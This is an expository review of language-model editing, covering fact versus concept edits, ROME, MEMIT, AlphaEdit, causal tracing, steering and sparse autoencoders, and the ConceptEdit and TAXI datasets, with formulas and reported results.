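# Editing concepts, categories and values in language models, and what follows from the edits

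## What a model edit is, and how a concept differs from a fact

Model editing means changing a trained language model's behaviour on a chosen target without retraining the model or altering the rest of its behaviour. A language model learns facts from text that stops at some date, so it misses later changes, such as a footballer's move to a new club. Some of the text is also wrong or dangerous. Retraining a large model from scratch to fix these problems takes a great deal of time and money, so researchers look for ways to make small, targeted changes instead.

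Most of this research changes single facts. A smaller body of work tries to change something broader, such as the meaning of a word or the values reflected in a model's choices. Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, call concept editing an emerging subfield of model editing. Outside researchers can edit a model's internals only if its developer has released them, so nearly all the experiments use open-weight models of roughly 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to the strongest current models.

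### The parts of a model that an edit touches

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model uses the last token's vector from the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. An edit can rewrite the weights, which changes the model permanently. It can also shift the activations while the model runs, which researchers call steering, and the effect ends when they stop applying it. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new information in the prompt.

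Within each layer, two components add to a token's vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP (many papers say "feed-forward layer"), works on each token's vector separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector $h$ of a token after layer $l$ as a running sum, where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP:

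$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

The MLP matters most for editing. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that these layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and proposed reading each one as a store of paired entries. Apart from some constant terms, the layer computes

$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

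where $x$ is the incoming vector and $f$ is a simple function that, in the standard case, turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of $K$ is a key, and the matching row of $V$ is its value. Multiplying $x$ by the keys gives every key a score, and the output is the sum of the values, each weighted by the score of its key. In the paper's illustration, one key scores high on text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value pushes the prediction towards "while".

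The team tested this reading by sampling 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and showing graduate students the 25 training passages that scored highest on each. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Patterns in the lower layers mostly involved wording, such as a shared last word, while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

That finding made it natural to think of an edit as changing an entry in a store, and *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) treats this idea as standard background. However, the store doesn't keep each fact in its own entry. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates hundreds of entries in each layer, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual entry. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), which tested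 ten editing methods, objects that nobody has verified the assumption that a model stores its facts locally.

### From one fact to four wider targets

Researchers who edit models write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. A fact edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object. For example, Meng and colleagues use an edit that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". The answer is deliberately false because training text is unlikely to have placed the tower in Paris, so if the model gives that answer, it comes from the edit.

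A concept edit is meant to change more than one such statement. It may change a definition. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) give a word such as "publisher" the definition of something else. The edit does not mention Victoria University Press, which is an instance of a publisher.

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) moves a single thing from one category to another without changing the categories' definitions. If an edit makes a cobra a dog, for example, the cobra should now bark and play fetch instead of hissing and slithering.

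Other edits target a whole subject area. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) studies methods for removing knowledge relevant to biological weapons, including parts of virology. These methods are meant to make the model unable to answer questions about the subject, rather than to insert a new answer.

A value is a stranger thing to edit than a fact, because no statement about the world has to change. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include achievement, power and benevolence. Strengthening achievement means making the model choose the action that fits achievement more often when it is asked what to do in a given situation.

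A category edit can have the same form as a fact edit, since (cobra, is a kind of, snake) is a triplet like any other, but it affects more of what the model can say. Moving the Space Needle to Paris also changes its country and its neighbours, while reclassifying a cobra as a dog could change almost everything the model can say about cobras. A triplet cannot express how much weight a model gives to a value such as achievement.

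### Three working notions of a concept

Researchers who edit concepts do not agree on what a concept is. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, say that defining the term precisely is nontrivial, and Rinberg and colleagues explicitly avoid defining it. In the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), the term covers anything from words that start with "anti-" to legal terminology. Editing research mostly uses three notions of a concept.

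Wang and colleagues treat a concept as a name paired with a definition, $C = (c, d)$. An edit keeps the name and replaces the definition, giving $C^* = (c, d^*)$. This is easy to check, because the model either produces the new definition or does not. The notation does not specify how the definition connects to the concept's instances inside the model, and that connection may be weak. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules, which are similar to definitions, through the layers of transformers. Formulas and verbal descriptions were concentrated in earlier layers, while concrete instances were more associated with middle layers. If definitions behave the same way, an edit could change a concept's description without changing its instances.

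Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside models, supplies a different notion: a concept is a direction in activation space. Each activation vector is a point in a space of very many dimensions, and texts that involve the concept lie further along some line than texts that do not. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) gives a simple recipe. Collect the activations at one layer for positive cases (harmless requests, say) and for negative cases (harmful ones), average each group, and subtract:

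$$v_{\text{concept}} = \mu_{\text{positive}} - \mu_{\text{negative}}$$

Yang and colleagues find their value directions by training linear probes, simple classifiers that turn a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the value is present. They keep only the probes that classify more than 95% of held-out examples correctly. The idea behind both procedures is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out a known weakness, which is that a probe may detect a concept in the activations even though the concept plays no part in what the model writes next. To show that the model relies on a direction, a researcher has to remove or alter it and see whether the behaviour changes. Even then, the edit may target something other than the intended concept. Han and colleagues compared four ways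 of editing concepts and found that neuron editing tended to locate patterns of text rather than their meaning.

Rinberg and colleagues define a concept, such as virology, as a set of facts, and use a classifier to determine which facts belong to it. This definition suits removal, where the aim is that the model can no longer answer questions on the subject, but what gets removed depends heavily on where the classifier draws the boundary. Facts about the immune response to a virus, for example, could be included in virology or left out.

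Whether an edit to a concept succeeds depends on what a concept is taken to be. Suppose somebody redefines "publisher". If a concept is a name with a definition, the edit has worked once the model writes out the new definition. If it is a direction, the edit has worked if moving along that direction changes how the model treats publishers. If it is a set of facts, the model's answers must change across the whole set. A model might recite the new definition but still list Victoria University Press as a publisher, passing the first test and failing the third. Some studies use one view of concepts to make the edit and another to test it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues look for the directions that encode a subject such as Harry Potter, remove them from the weights, and judge the result by 50 questions about the subject.

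### Four measures of an edit

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, set out the standard formal account. Call the model before the edit $f$ and the model after it $f_e$; the edit pairs a question $x_e$ with a new answer $y_e$. A successful edit satisfies

$$f_e(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope} \end{cases}$$

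The scope of an edit contains the original question and its close equivalents. Questions unrelated to the edit lie outside the scope, and the model should answer them exactly as before. Edit success measures whether the model gives the new answer to the original question, generalization whether it does so for the equivalents, and locality whether its answers outside the scope stay the same. Portability measures whether the model can also use the new information.

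An entry from Wang and colleagues' dataset shows how the measures apply to a concept. It redefines "military person" as someone who rides horses in races, which is the definition of a jockey.

| Measure | What it records | Example prompt | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success (also reliability, efficacy) | How often the new answer appears for the question that the edit used | "The definition of military person is" | The jockey's definition |
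| Generalization | How often it also appears when the question is rephrased | "To put it simply, military person refers to" | The jockey's definition |
| Locality (also specificity) | How far answers outside the scope stay the same | "The definition of bacteria is" | Whatever the model gave before |
| Portability | How often the model is right when the edit is only one step towards the answer | "Which animal does a military person work with?" | A horse |

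I invented the portability prompt as an illustration, because Wang and colleagues use only the other three measures, plus two of their own for concepts. The usual example of portability involves a fact. Yao and colleagues edit the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, then ask which city he lived in as a student. The answer should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. Scores on such questions are much lower than on the other measures. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues' editing method reached 99% on edit success and 95% on generalization, but only 51% on questions that needed one further step.

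Locality scores depend heavily on which questions the tester counts as unrelated. T-Patcher, a method that adds one neuron for each correction, left 96% of GPT-J's other answers intact on a benchmark that draws its unrelated questions from a separate general-knowledge collection. On a benchmark that asks about facts of the same type as the edited one, the figure was 8%. Deciding what is unrelated is harder when the edit changes a concept. If the edited concept is "military person", "bacteria" is clearly unrelated, but "soldier" and "jockey" are harder to classify.

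### Entailed and collateral changes

An entailed change is a change in another belief that ought to follow from the edit, and a collateral change is one that ought not to. If an edit reclassifies Siamese cats as dogs, the entailed changes are that they bark and no longer meow. Losing their fur or four legs would be a collateral change.

The literature uses "ripple effect" for both entailed and unintended changes. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use it for entailed changes in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, if Lionel Messi joins another team, the league he plays in and his country of residence may have to change as well. They define an edit's severity as the number of facts it affects. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also changes the location of the Colosseum and the language of the city, whereas giving the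 musician Prince another sibling affects fewer facts. Rinberg and colleagues use the phrase for unintended changes, as when removing virology makes a model worse at questions about allergies. A large ripple effect is therefore desirable in Cohen and colleagues' sense but usually undesirable in Rinberg and colleagues' sense.

The line between the two is sometimes hard to draw. Rinberg and colleagues accept that removing a subject unavoidably affects some other knowledge, because a model can rebuild a lost capability from harmless pieces of knowledge, and a clean removal would have to take those pieces too. Redefining a concept can also be ambiguous. If "military person" is redefined to mean a jockey, it might follow either that the American general Earle Wheeler is no longer a military person or that he rode racehorses. Wang and colleagues adopt the first reading.

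Logic doesn't determine which other values should change when one value is edited. Yang and colleagues found that when an existing steering method was used to strengthen achievement in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it also strengthened power and stimulation. They count every such rise as leakage, but consider leakage easier to control when it stays among values that Schwartz's theory groups together. Someone who thinks that valuing achievement naturally involves valuing power to some degree could say that the edit entails part of the rise in power.

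### Why reach is both the aim and the risk

Concept edits are appealing because one edit could do the work of many fact edits. Powell and colleagues take up a complaint by Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad, who likened fact editing to "emptying the ocean with a spoon" because there are too many facts to correct one at a time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the same obstacle to removing knowledge. Anyone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of uranium by fact edits would have to list every relation the model stores about uranium and edit each one. A concept edit would make that list unnecessary. People often learn this way. Someone who hears that a Pekingese is a breed of dog can conclude that it barks without being told.

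A bad fact edit spoils some answers about one subject, but a bad concept edit can spoil answers about every instance of the concept and about neighbouring concepts. A tester who checks only the target will miss those errors. It is also hard to control how far an edit spreads. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) arranged knowledge in hierarchies, on the principle that a change at the root should affect everything below it and a change at a leaf should stay there. Editing tended to spread too far, especially at the lower levels. Unlearning, which tries to make a model forget, often spread too little.

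## How edits are made inside a model

Fine-tuning and rank-one edits both change a model's weights. For language models, researchers built these methods to edit single facts and only later applied them to concepts, so they are easiest to explain with a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle.

### Fine-tuning under a limit

The simplest way to edit a model is to train it a little more on the new statement. Training computes a loss, a number that is high when the model assigns the desired answer a low probability, and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. A few such steps on "The Space Needle is located in the city of Paris" will make the model answer Paris, but the procedure doesn't prevent its answers about other landmarks from changing too.

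*Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020) added some protection. Ideally, one would limit how much worse the model may become on all the facts that should stay the same, but checking those facts during training is expensive. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far the weights may move instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \text{Loss}(\theta;\ \text{new facts}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert \le \delta$$

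Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones and $\delta$ for the largest distance allowed between them. The distance is limited because a model whose weights have barely changed should answer most questions as it did before.

The limit improves locality but worsens generalization. Meng and colleagues measured this on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using CounterFact, their benchmark of about 22,000 false statements like the one about Paris. They counted an edit as successful if it made the false answer more probable than the true one. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer succeeded on 88% of rephrased prompts, but the model kept the right answer for only 40% of similar subjects that the edit should not have affected. With the limit, the figures were 49% and 70%. MEND, which trains a second network to turn the raw weight change into a better one, scored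 65% and 38%.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

One can try to find where the model recalls a fact and write the new one there, rather than just training a layer. Meng and colleagues look for this location with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally and the researchers record all its activations.
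2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation continue.

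If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information about the fact. The size of the recovery is the activation's indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where the information passes through the model. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name. Wang and colleagues later used the same procedure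 to trace the concept "publisher".

### The rank-one edit

To test that conclusion, Meng and colleagues used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to write new facts into a single MLP layer. ROME treats the layer's second weight matrix, $W$, as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. The key is the whole list of scores that the entries receive, so a single fact can draw on many entries at once. This differs slightly from Geva and colleagues' account, in which each entry has its own key.

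The researchers first find the key for the subject. They run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", record the list of scores at the last token each time, and average the lists. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name.

Next they need a value $v$ to represent being in Paris. They search for a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when substituted for the layer's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the tower's location but not what kind of thing it is.

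The last step changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + L\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}, \qquad L = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

- $W$ is the matrix before the edit and $W_{\text{new}}$ the matrix after it.
- $k$ is the key for the subject, and $v$ is the value it should now produce.
- $v - Wk$ is the gap between the desired value and the current one.
- $C$ describes the keys that ordinary text produces. It is the sum of $k_i k_i^{\top}$ over keys $k_i$ from a sample of Wikipedia text, and $C^{-1}$ is its inverse.
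- $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so $(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k$ is a single number. Dividing by it makes $W_{\text{new}}k$ exactly equal to $v$.
- $L$ is the gap after this division. Multiplying the column $L$ by the row $(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$ gives a matrix whose columns are all multiples of $L$, which is what "rank one" means.

Many matrices would turn $k$ into $v$. If the original $W$ was the best fit to the model's existing keys and values, ROME's edited matrix changes the outputs for those keys the least, measured by squared error. On CounterFact, ROME's edits succeeded on 96% of rephrased prompts. The edited model gave the right answer for 75% of similar subjects, compared with 78% for the unedited model.

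The mathematics came from work on images, which dealt with concepts from the start. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau and colleagues (2020) inserted new key-value pairs into image generators to change general rules about what the generators drew. Santurkar and colleagues (2021) did something similar with image classifiers in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*. Such a rule applies to every picture that contains the relevant kind of object. Researchers narrowed the target to one statement at a time when they applied the method to language models, and concept editing widens it again.

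### Why an edit spreads by overlap

The formula also gives the edit's effect on any other input to the layer. If some other piece of text produces the key $x$, its value changes by

$$W_{\text{new}}x - Wx = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}x}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

The edit therefore shifts the output for every key in the same direction, $v - Wk$, and the fraction determines how far. The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that has no overlap with it.

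An example with two dimensions makes this concrete. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that before the edit every key produces a value equal to itself. The edit should make $k = (1, 0)$ produce $v = (0, 1)$. The gap is $(-1, 1)$ and the denominator is 1, which gives

$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

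The edited key now produces $(0, 1)$, as intended. The key $(0, 1)$ is orthogonal to the edited key, so it still produces $(0, 1)$. The key $(0.8, 0.6)$ was not meant to change either, but it points mostly the same way as the edited key, so it receives 80% of the edit and its output changes from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0, 1.4)$.

$C$ is there to reduce such damage to common keys. Suppose $(0.8, 0.6)$ turns up so often in ordinary text that $C$ becomes

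$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 6.76 & 4.32 \\ 4.32 & 4.24 \end{pmatrix}$$

The same edit now shifts that common key by only 19% of the gap, but the rare key $(0, 1)$, which was safe before, now produces roughly $(1.02, -0.02)$. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to keep keys apart, but the same trade-off between common and rare keys arises when they crowd together.

So an edit spreads through the layer by overlap between internal inputs, or keys. If "Space Needle" and the name of another tower produce similar keys, the edit also shifts the model towards placing that tower in Paris. A statement that follows logically from the edit isn't affected unless its key happens to be similar. Redefining "publisher" in this way would affect Victoria University Press only to the extent that the two names produce overlapping keys, regardless of whether the press is in fact a publisher.

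Later layers can still use the changed value sensibly. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. But an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", because the model starts from a different subject and so from a different key. Newer models have similar limits. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, after being edited with ROME, scored 98% on the edited statements but 24% on questions that combined them with other facts, compared with 25% on those questions before any edit.

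### Thousands of edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and the damage from repeated edits adds up. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. They collect the new keys as the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the desired values as the columns of $V_1$, and change the weights by

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

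*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, which is to store new facts while preserving old ones. ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs. A constant that multiplies $C$ sets how much weight the old pairs receive.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change needed by layer 8, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on, so that each layer contributes about equally. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 97% of the original questions and 90% of the rephrased ones. After 10,000 ROME edits made one after another, the figures were 21% and 20%, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27% to 1%.

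How close MEMIT gets to a desired value depends on how crowded that part of the layer already is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, worked out that a single edit achieves a fraction $E/(1+E)$ of the intended change in a layer's output, where

$$E = \frac{1}{\mu}\,k^{\top}C^{-1}k$$

and $\mu$ is the weight on old knowledge. $E$ is large when ordinary text rarely uses the key's direction, and small when the direction is common. Edits in common directions are therefore both harder to make and more likely to clash with existing facts. This could matter for concepts, if the key for a general word lies closer to common directions than the key for an obscure person does, but the experiments used facts and did not test it.

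AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, aims to rule out interference altogether. It takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, $K_0$, and looks for directions that those keys do not use. Together these directions form what mathematicians call a null space. A projection matrix $P$ strips everything else out of the weight change, so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$ and

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

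The layer then gives the same output as before for every protected key. In the two-dimensional example, the edit could still be made with $(0.8, 0.6)$ protected, but $(0, 1)$ would then produce about $(1.33, -0.33)$. If both keys needed protection, no direction would be left for the edit, so it would be impossible.

Almost no direction in a real model is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the keys use it, is at most 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only the sampled facts. After 2,000 sequential edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, AlphaEdit reached 99% edit success on CounterFact, compared with 66% for MEMIT. Its locality score was also better, at 68% against 52%, but the unedited model had scored 89%, so the proof that preserved knowledge stays the same evidently does not cover all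 the knowledge one would want to preserve.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly identical scores when they repeated the experiment. AlphaEdit remained stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 2,000 edits lowered locality from 85% to 60%. Some recent editors remain stable over 20,000 edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, traced this stability to one shared step, which rescales the signals behind each edit using running averages from all the edits so far. Performance collapsed when they removed that step.

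### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds where a model stores its facts. Meng and colleagues reported that edits worked best, on average, in the middle layers that tracing had identified. Hase and colleagues tested whether this held for individual facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that layer should work better than editing a layer where tracing finds little effect.

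*Does Localization Inform Editing?* took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one in several different layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had located there, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

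Tracing explained little of the variation in ROME's success partly because there was little variation to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. But they also tested fine-tuning and four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In those experiments the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, leaving more for tracing to explain. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%, and it added only about 3% even in the task designed to resemble it as closely as possible, where the model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

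Tracing shows where information about a fact travels, but the best place to edit may be elsewhere. Hase and colleagues suggest this is because information builds up gradually as a vector passes through the layers, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing did help establish that the last token of the subject's name matters, and edits at that token work better on average than edits elsewhere. Hase and colleagues tested only short English statements of fact, on models no larger than GPT-J, and warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

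This weakens the argument for locating a concept before editing it, but the editing methods work whether or not their original justification was right. Many researchers now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, applied ROME in a software toolkit's default layer, and Liu and colleagues analysed layer 8 of two models because earlier work commonly used it. These layer choices come from experiments on facts and may not suit definitions or values. A successful edit also doesn't show that the model stores a concept in the edited layer, since an edit elsewhere might have worked just as well.

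### Editing through the prompt

In-context editing doesn't change the weights, so there is no need to choose where in the model to make the edit. The simplest form is to put the new fact in the prompt before the question. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) compares this method with MEMIT. An in-context edit can be any text, such as a new definition of "publisher", whereas MEMIT needs a subject, a relation and an object.

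More elaborate versions add examples that show the model how far the edit should reach. A retriever, a component that searches a pool of examples, picks out the most relevant ones, and the final prompt is

$$P^* = P + \langle d_1, \ldots, d_m \rangle$$

where $P$ is the original prompt and each $d$ is an example. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three types. "Copy" examples repeat the new fact. "Update" examples reword the question before giving the new answer, which encourages generalization. "Retain" examples state a neighbouring fact that should stay the same, such as the location of the Golden Gate Bridge when the edit moves the Space Needle.

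*Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) states that too many unhelpful "retain" examples lengthen the prompt and can push the model back to its old knowledge, so it trains a retriever to choose how many examples each question needs. An in-context edit lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt.

The overlap formula doesn't apply here, since no weight matrix changes. Whether the new information affects a related belief depends on how the model uses the text it is given.

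### Steering, neurons and sparse autoencoders

An edit such as "be angrier" doesn't fit the form of a subject, a relation and an object, so researchers usually work on directions or features inside the model. Han and colleagues describe the three main techniques in a common notation.

Steering uses a concept direction $v$, the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the running sum $h$ at a chosen layer as the model writes:

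$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and a negative value suppresses the concept. The same vector is added at every step, whatever the text is about.

Neuron editing works on the individual entries in an MLP layer, which researchers also call neurons. The first task is to find the neurons that matter for a word such as "anger". Taking one neuron at a time, Han and colleagues raise its activation from zero to its normal level $w$ and add up the effect on the probability $P$ of the word:

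$$\text{Attr} = w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

With everything else held fixed, this equals the word's probability when the neuron is at its normal level minus its probability when the neuron is switched off. They keep the 400 to 500 neurons that score high most consistently and multiply their activations by a constant. Multiplying a neuron's activation has the same effect as multiplying its column in the weight matrix, so one could make the change permanent by editing the weights. Yang and colleagues also edit values through neurons, with a method called NeVA.

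The trouble with neurons is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a combination of many more features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(W_1h + b_1), \qquad h_{\text{rec}} = W_2c + b_2$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each number in $c$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_2$ is that feature's direction in the model. The autoencoder is trained to make $h_{\text{rec}}$ close to $h$ while keeping most of $c$ at zero. To edit a concept, researchers set its feature to a chosen strength and pass the reconstructed vector to the next layer. PISCES, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method for removing concepts, also relies on separating features, but it changes the model's weights.

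To find which feature stands for anger, Han and colleagues rank the features by their influence on the desired word, then turn each of the top ten up to an extreme level and read what the model writes. With the right feature set to 100, the model repeats "anger" over and over. The right feature was among the top ten 79.8% of the time.

These techniques have more in common with weight editing than the division suggests. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues treat both fine-tuning and steering as weight updates that a control signal switches on while the model runs. They judge each method by how strongly the model leans towards the concept and whether its text remains coherent and useful.

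### Four methods compared on emotions

Han and colleagues used steering, neuron editing, sparse autoencoders and fine-tuning to strengthen six emotions in two open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They counted an edit as successful when GPT-4 rated the edited text as expressing more of the emotion than the original. GPT-4's ratings matched human checks about 92% of the time. The table gives the average success rate over the six emotions.

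| Model and layer | Neuron editing | Fine-tuning | Sparse autoencoder | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 5 | 38% | 39% | no feature found | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 34% | 26% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 47% | 36% | 73% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | 46% | 34% | no feature found for most emotions | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 15 | 45% | 26% | no feature found for most emotions | 99% |
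| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 48% | 27% | 96% | 47% |

Changing the activations directly worked much better than changing neurons or weights in nearly every case. Han and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders are the most reliable method. This is true on average in the layers where they could find the features, but they mostly couldn't find them in the earlier layers, where steering succeeded almost every time. They acknowledge that fine-tuning may have done poorly because the training set was small and simple.

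The methods also differed in what they changed. Han and colleagues strengthened the concept of anger on the prompt "Your morning starts with your favorite breakfast. You feel" and measured the probability of various words. The sparse autoencoder made "anger" about 1,100 times more likely and synonyms such as "rage" about 220 times more likely. Steering made both about nine times more likely. Neuron editing made "anger" seven times more likely, but it did not double the probability of the synonyms, and the probability of related words such as "argument" did not change. After neuron editing, the model still described a pleasant morning, but without the word "happy". Han and colleagues therefore claim that neuron editing finds patterns of text instead of meanings, but this claim needs more support because the published figures come from a single prompt.

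Another example shows a difference that the success rate doesn't capture. Asked to continue a story about finding an old family photo album, the model with the edited feature wrote that "you" were angry with your parents for not sharing it. The steered model wrote vaguely about "a strong emotion" and the tone of somebody's words. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the autoencoder's flexibility, since its correction depends on the current text, while steering adds the same vector every time.

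They also asked whether the methods act on the same neurons. For steering and the autoencoder, they calculated which neuron changes would have produced the same shift in activations. In layer 30 of Llama, these two sets of neurons overlapped by 66%, while neuron editing and fine-tuning overlapped by 6% and the remaining pairs by less than 3%. They take this as evidence for two families of methods. But both calculations divide by the neuron's original activation, so neurons that were almost inactive will tend to rank high in both, which may explain some of the 66% overlap. The 6% overlap is also weak evidence that neuron editing and fine-tuning work in the same way.

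General ability changed little. Gemma's average over five standard tests fell from 61.6% to between 60.4% and 61.4%, depending on the method. Llama's average appeared to rise, but most of the gain came from one test, on which every edited version scored 15 to 19 points above the original. An edit for anger or joy is unlikely to improve a model's common sense that much, so the original was probably scored differently.

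The experiment shows that one can strengthen or weaken a concept in a model's writing, for example by making the model sound angry, and that editing a feature does this more cleanly than editing neurons. It doesn't test whether the same tools could change how a model defines a concept, such as what it takes anger to be, or move a thing from one category to another.

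## Redefining a concept and moving things between categories

Two datasets from 2024 test edits that change what a word means or which category a thing belongs to. In ConceptEdit, Wang and colleagues give a word the definition of another word and check whether the model still counts the old instances under it. In TAXI, Powell and colleagues move a thing into a new category and check whether the model then gives it that category's properties. The original results come from models released in 2023 or earlier, so they are more useful as history than as a measure of current models.

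### Giving a word another word's definition

Wang and colleagues started from DBpedia, a public database that sorts things into a tree of classes. They dropped the classes without instances, which left 452 concepts with 8,767 instances in total. They took the definitions from Wikidata, another public database, and checked them by hand. An edit makes the model complete the prompt "The definition of publisher is" with another concept's definition, such as "very tall building" for skyscraper.

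The replacement comes either from the same superclass, one of 22 broad groups at the top of the tree, or from a different one. For example, "military person" receives the definition of a jockey in the first case and of a settlement in the second. A swap within a superclass should be easier, because the two concepts have something in common. The researchers restored the original model after every edit, so no edit could affect the next.

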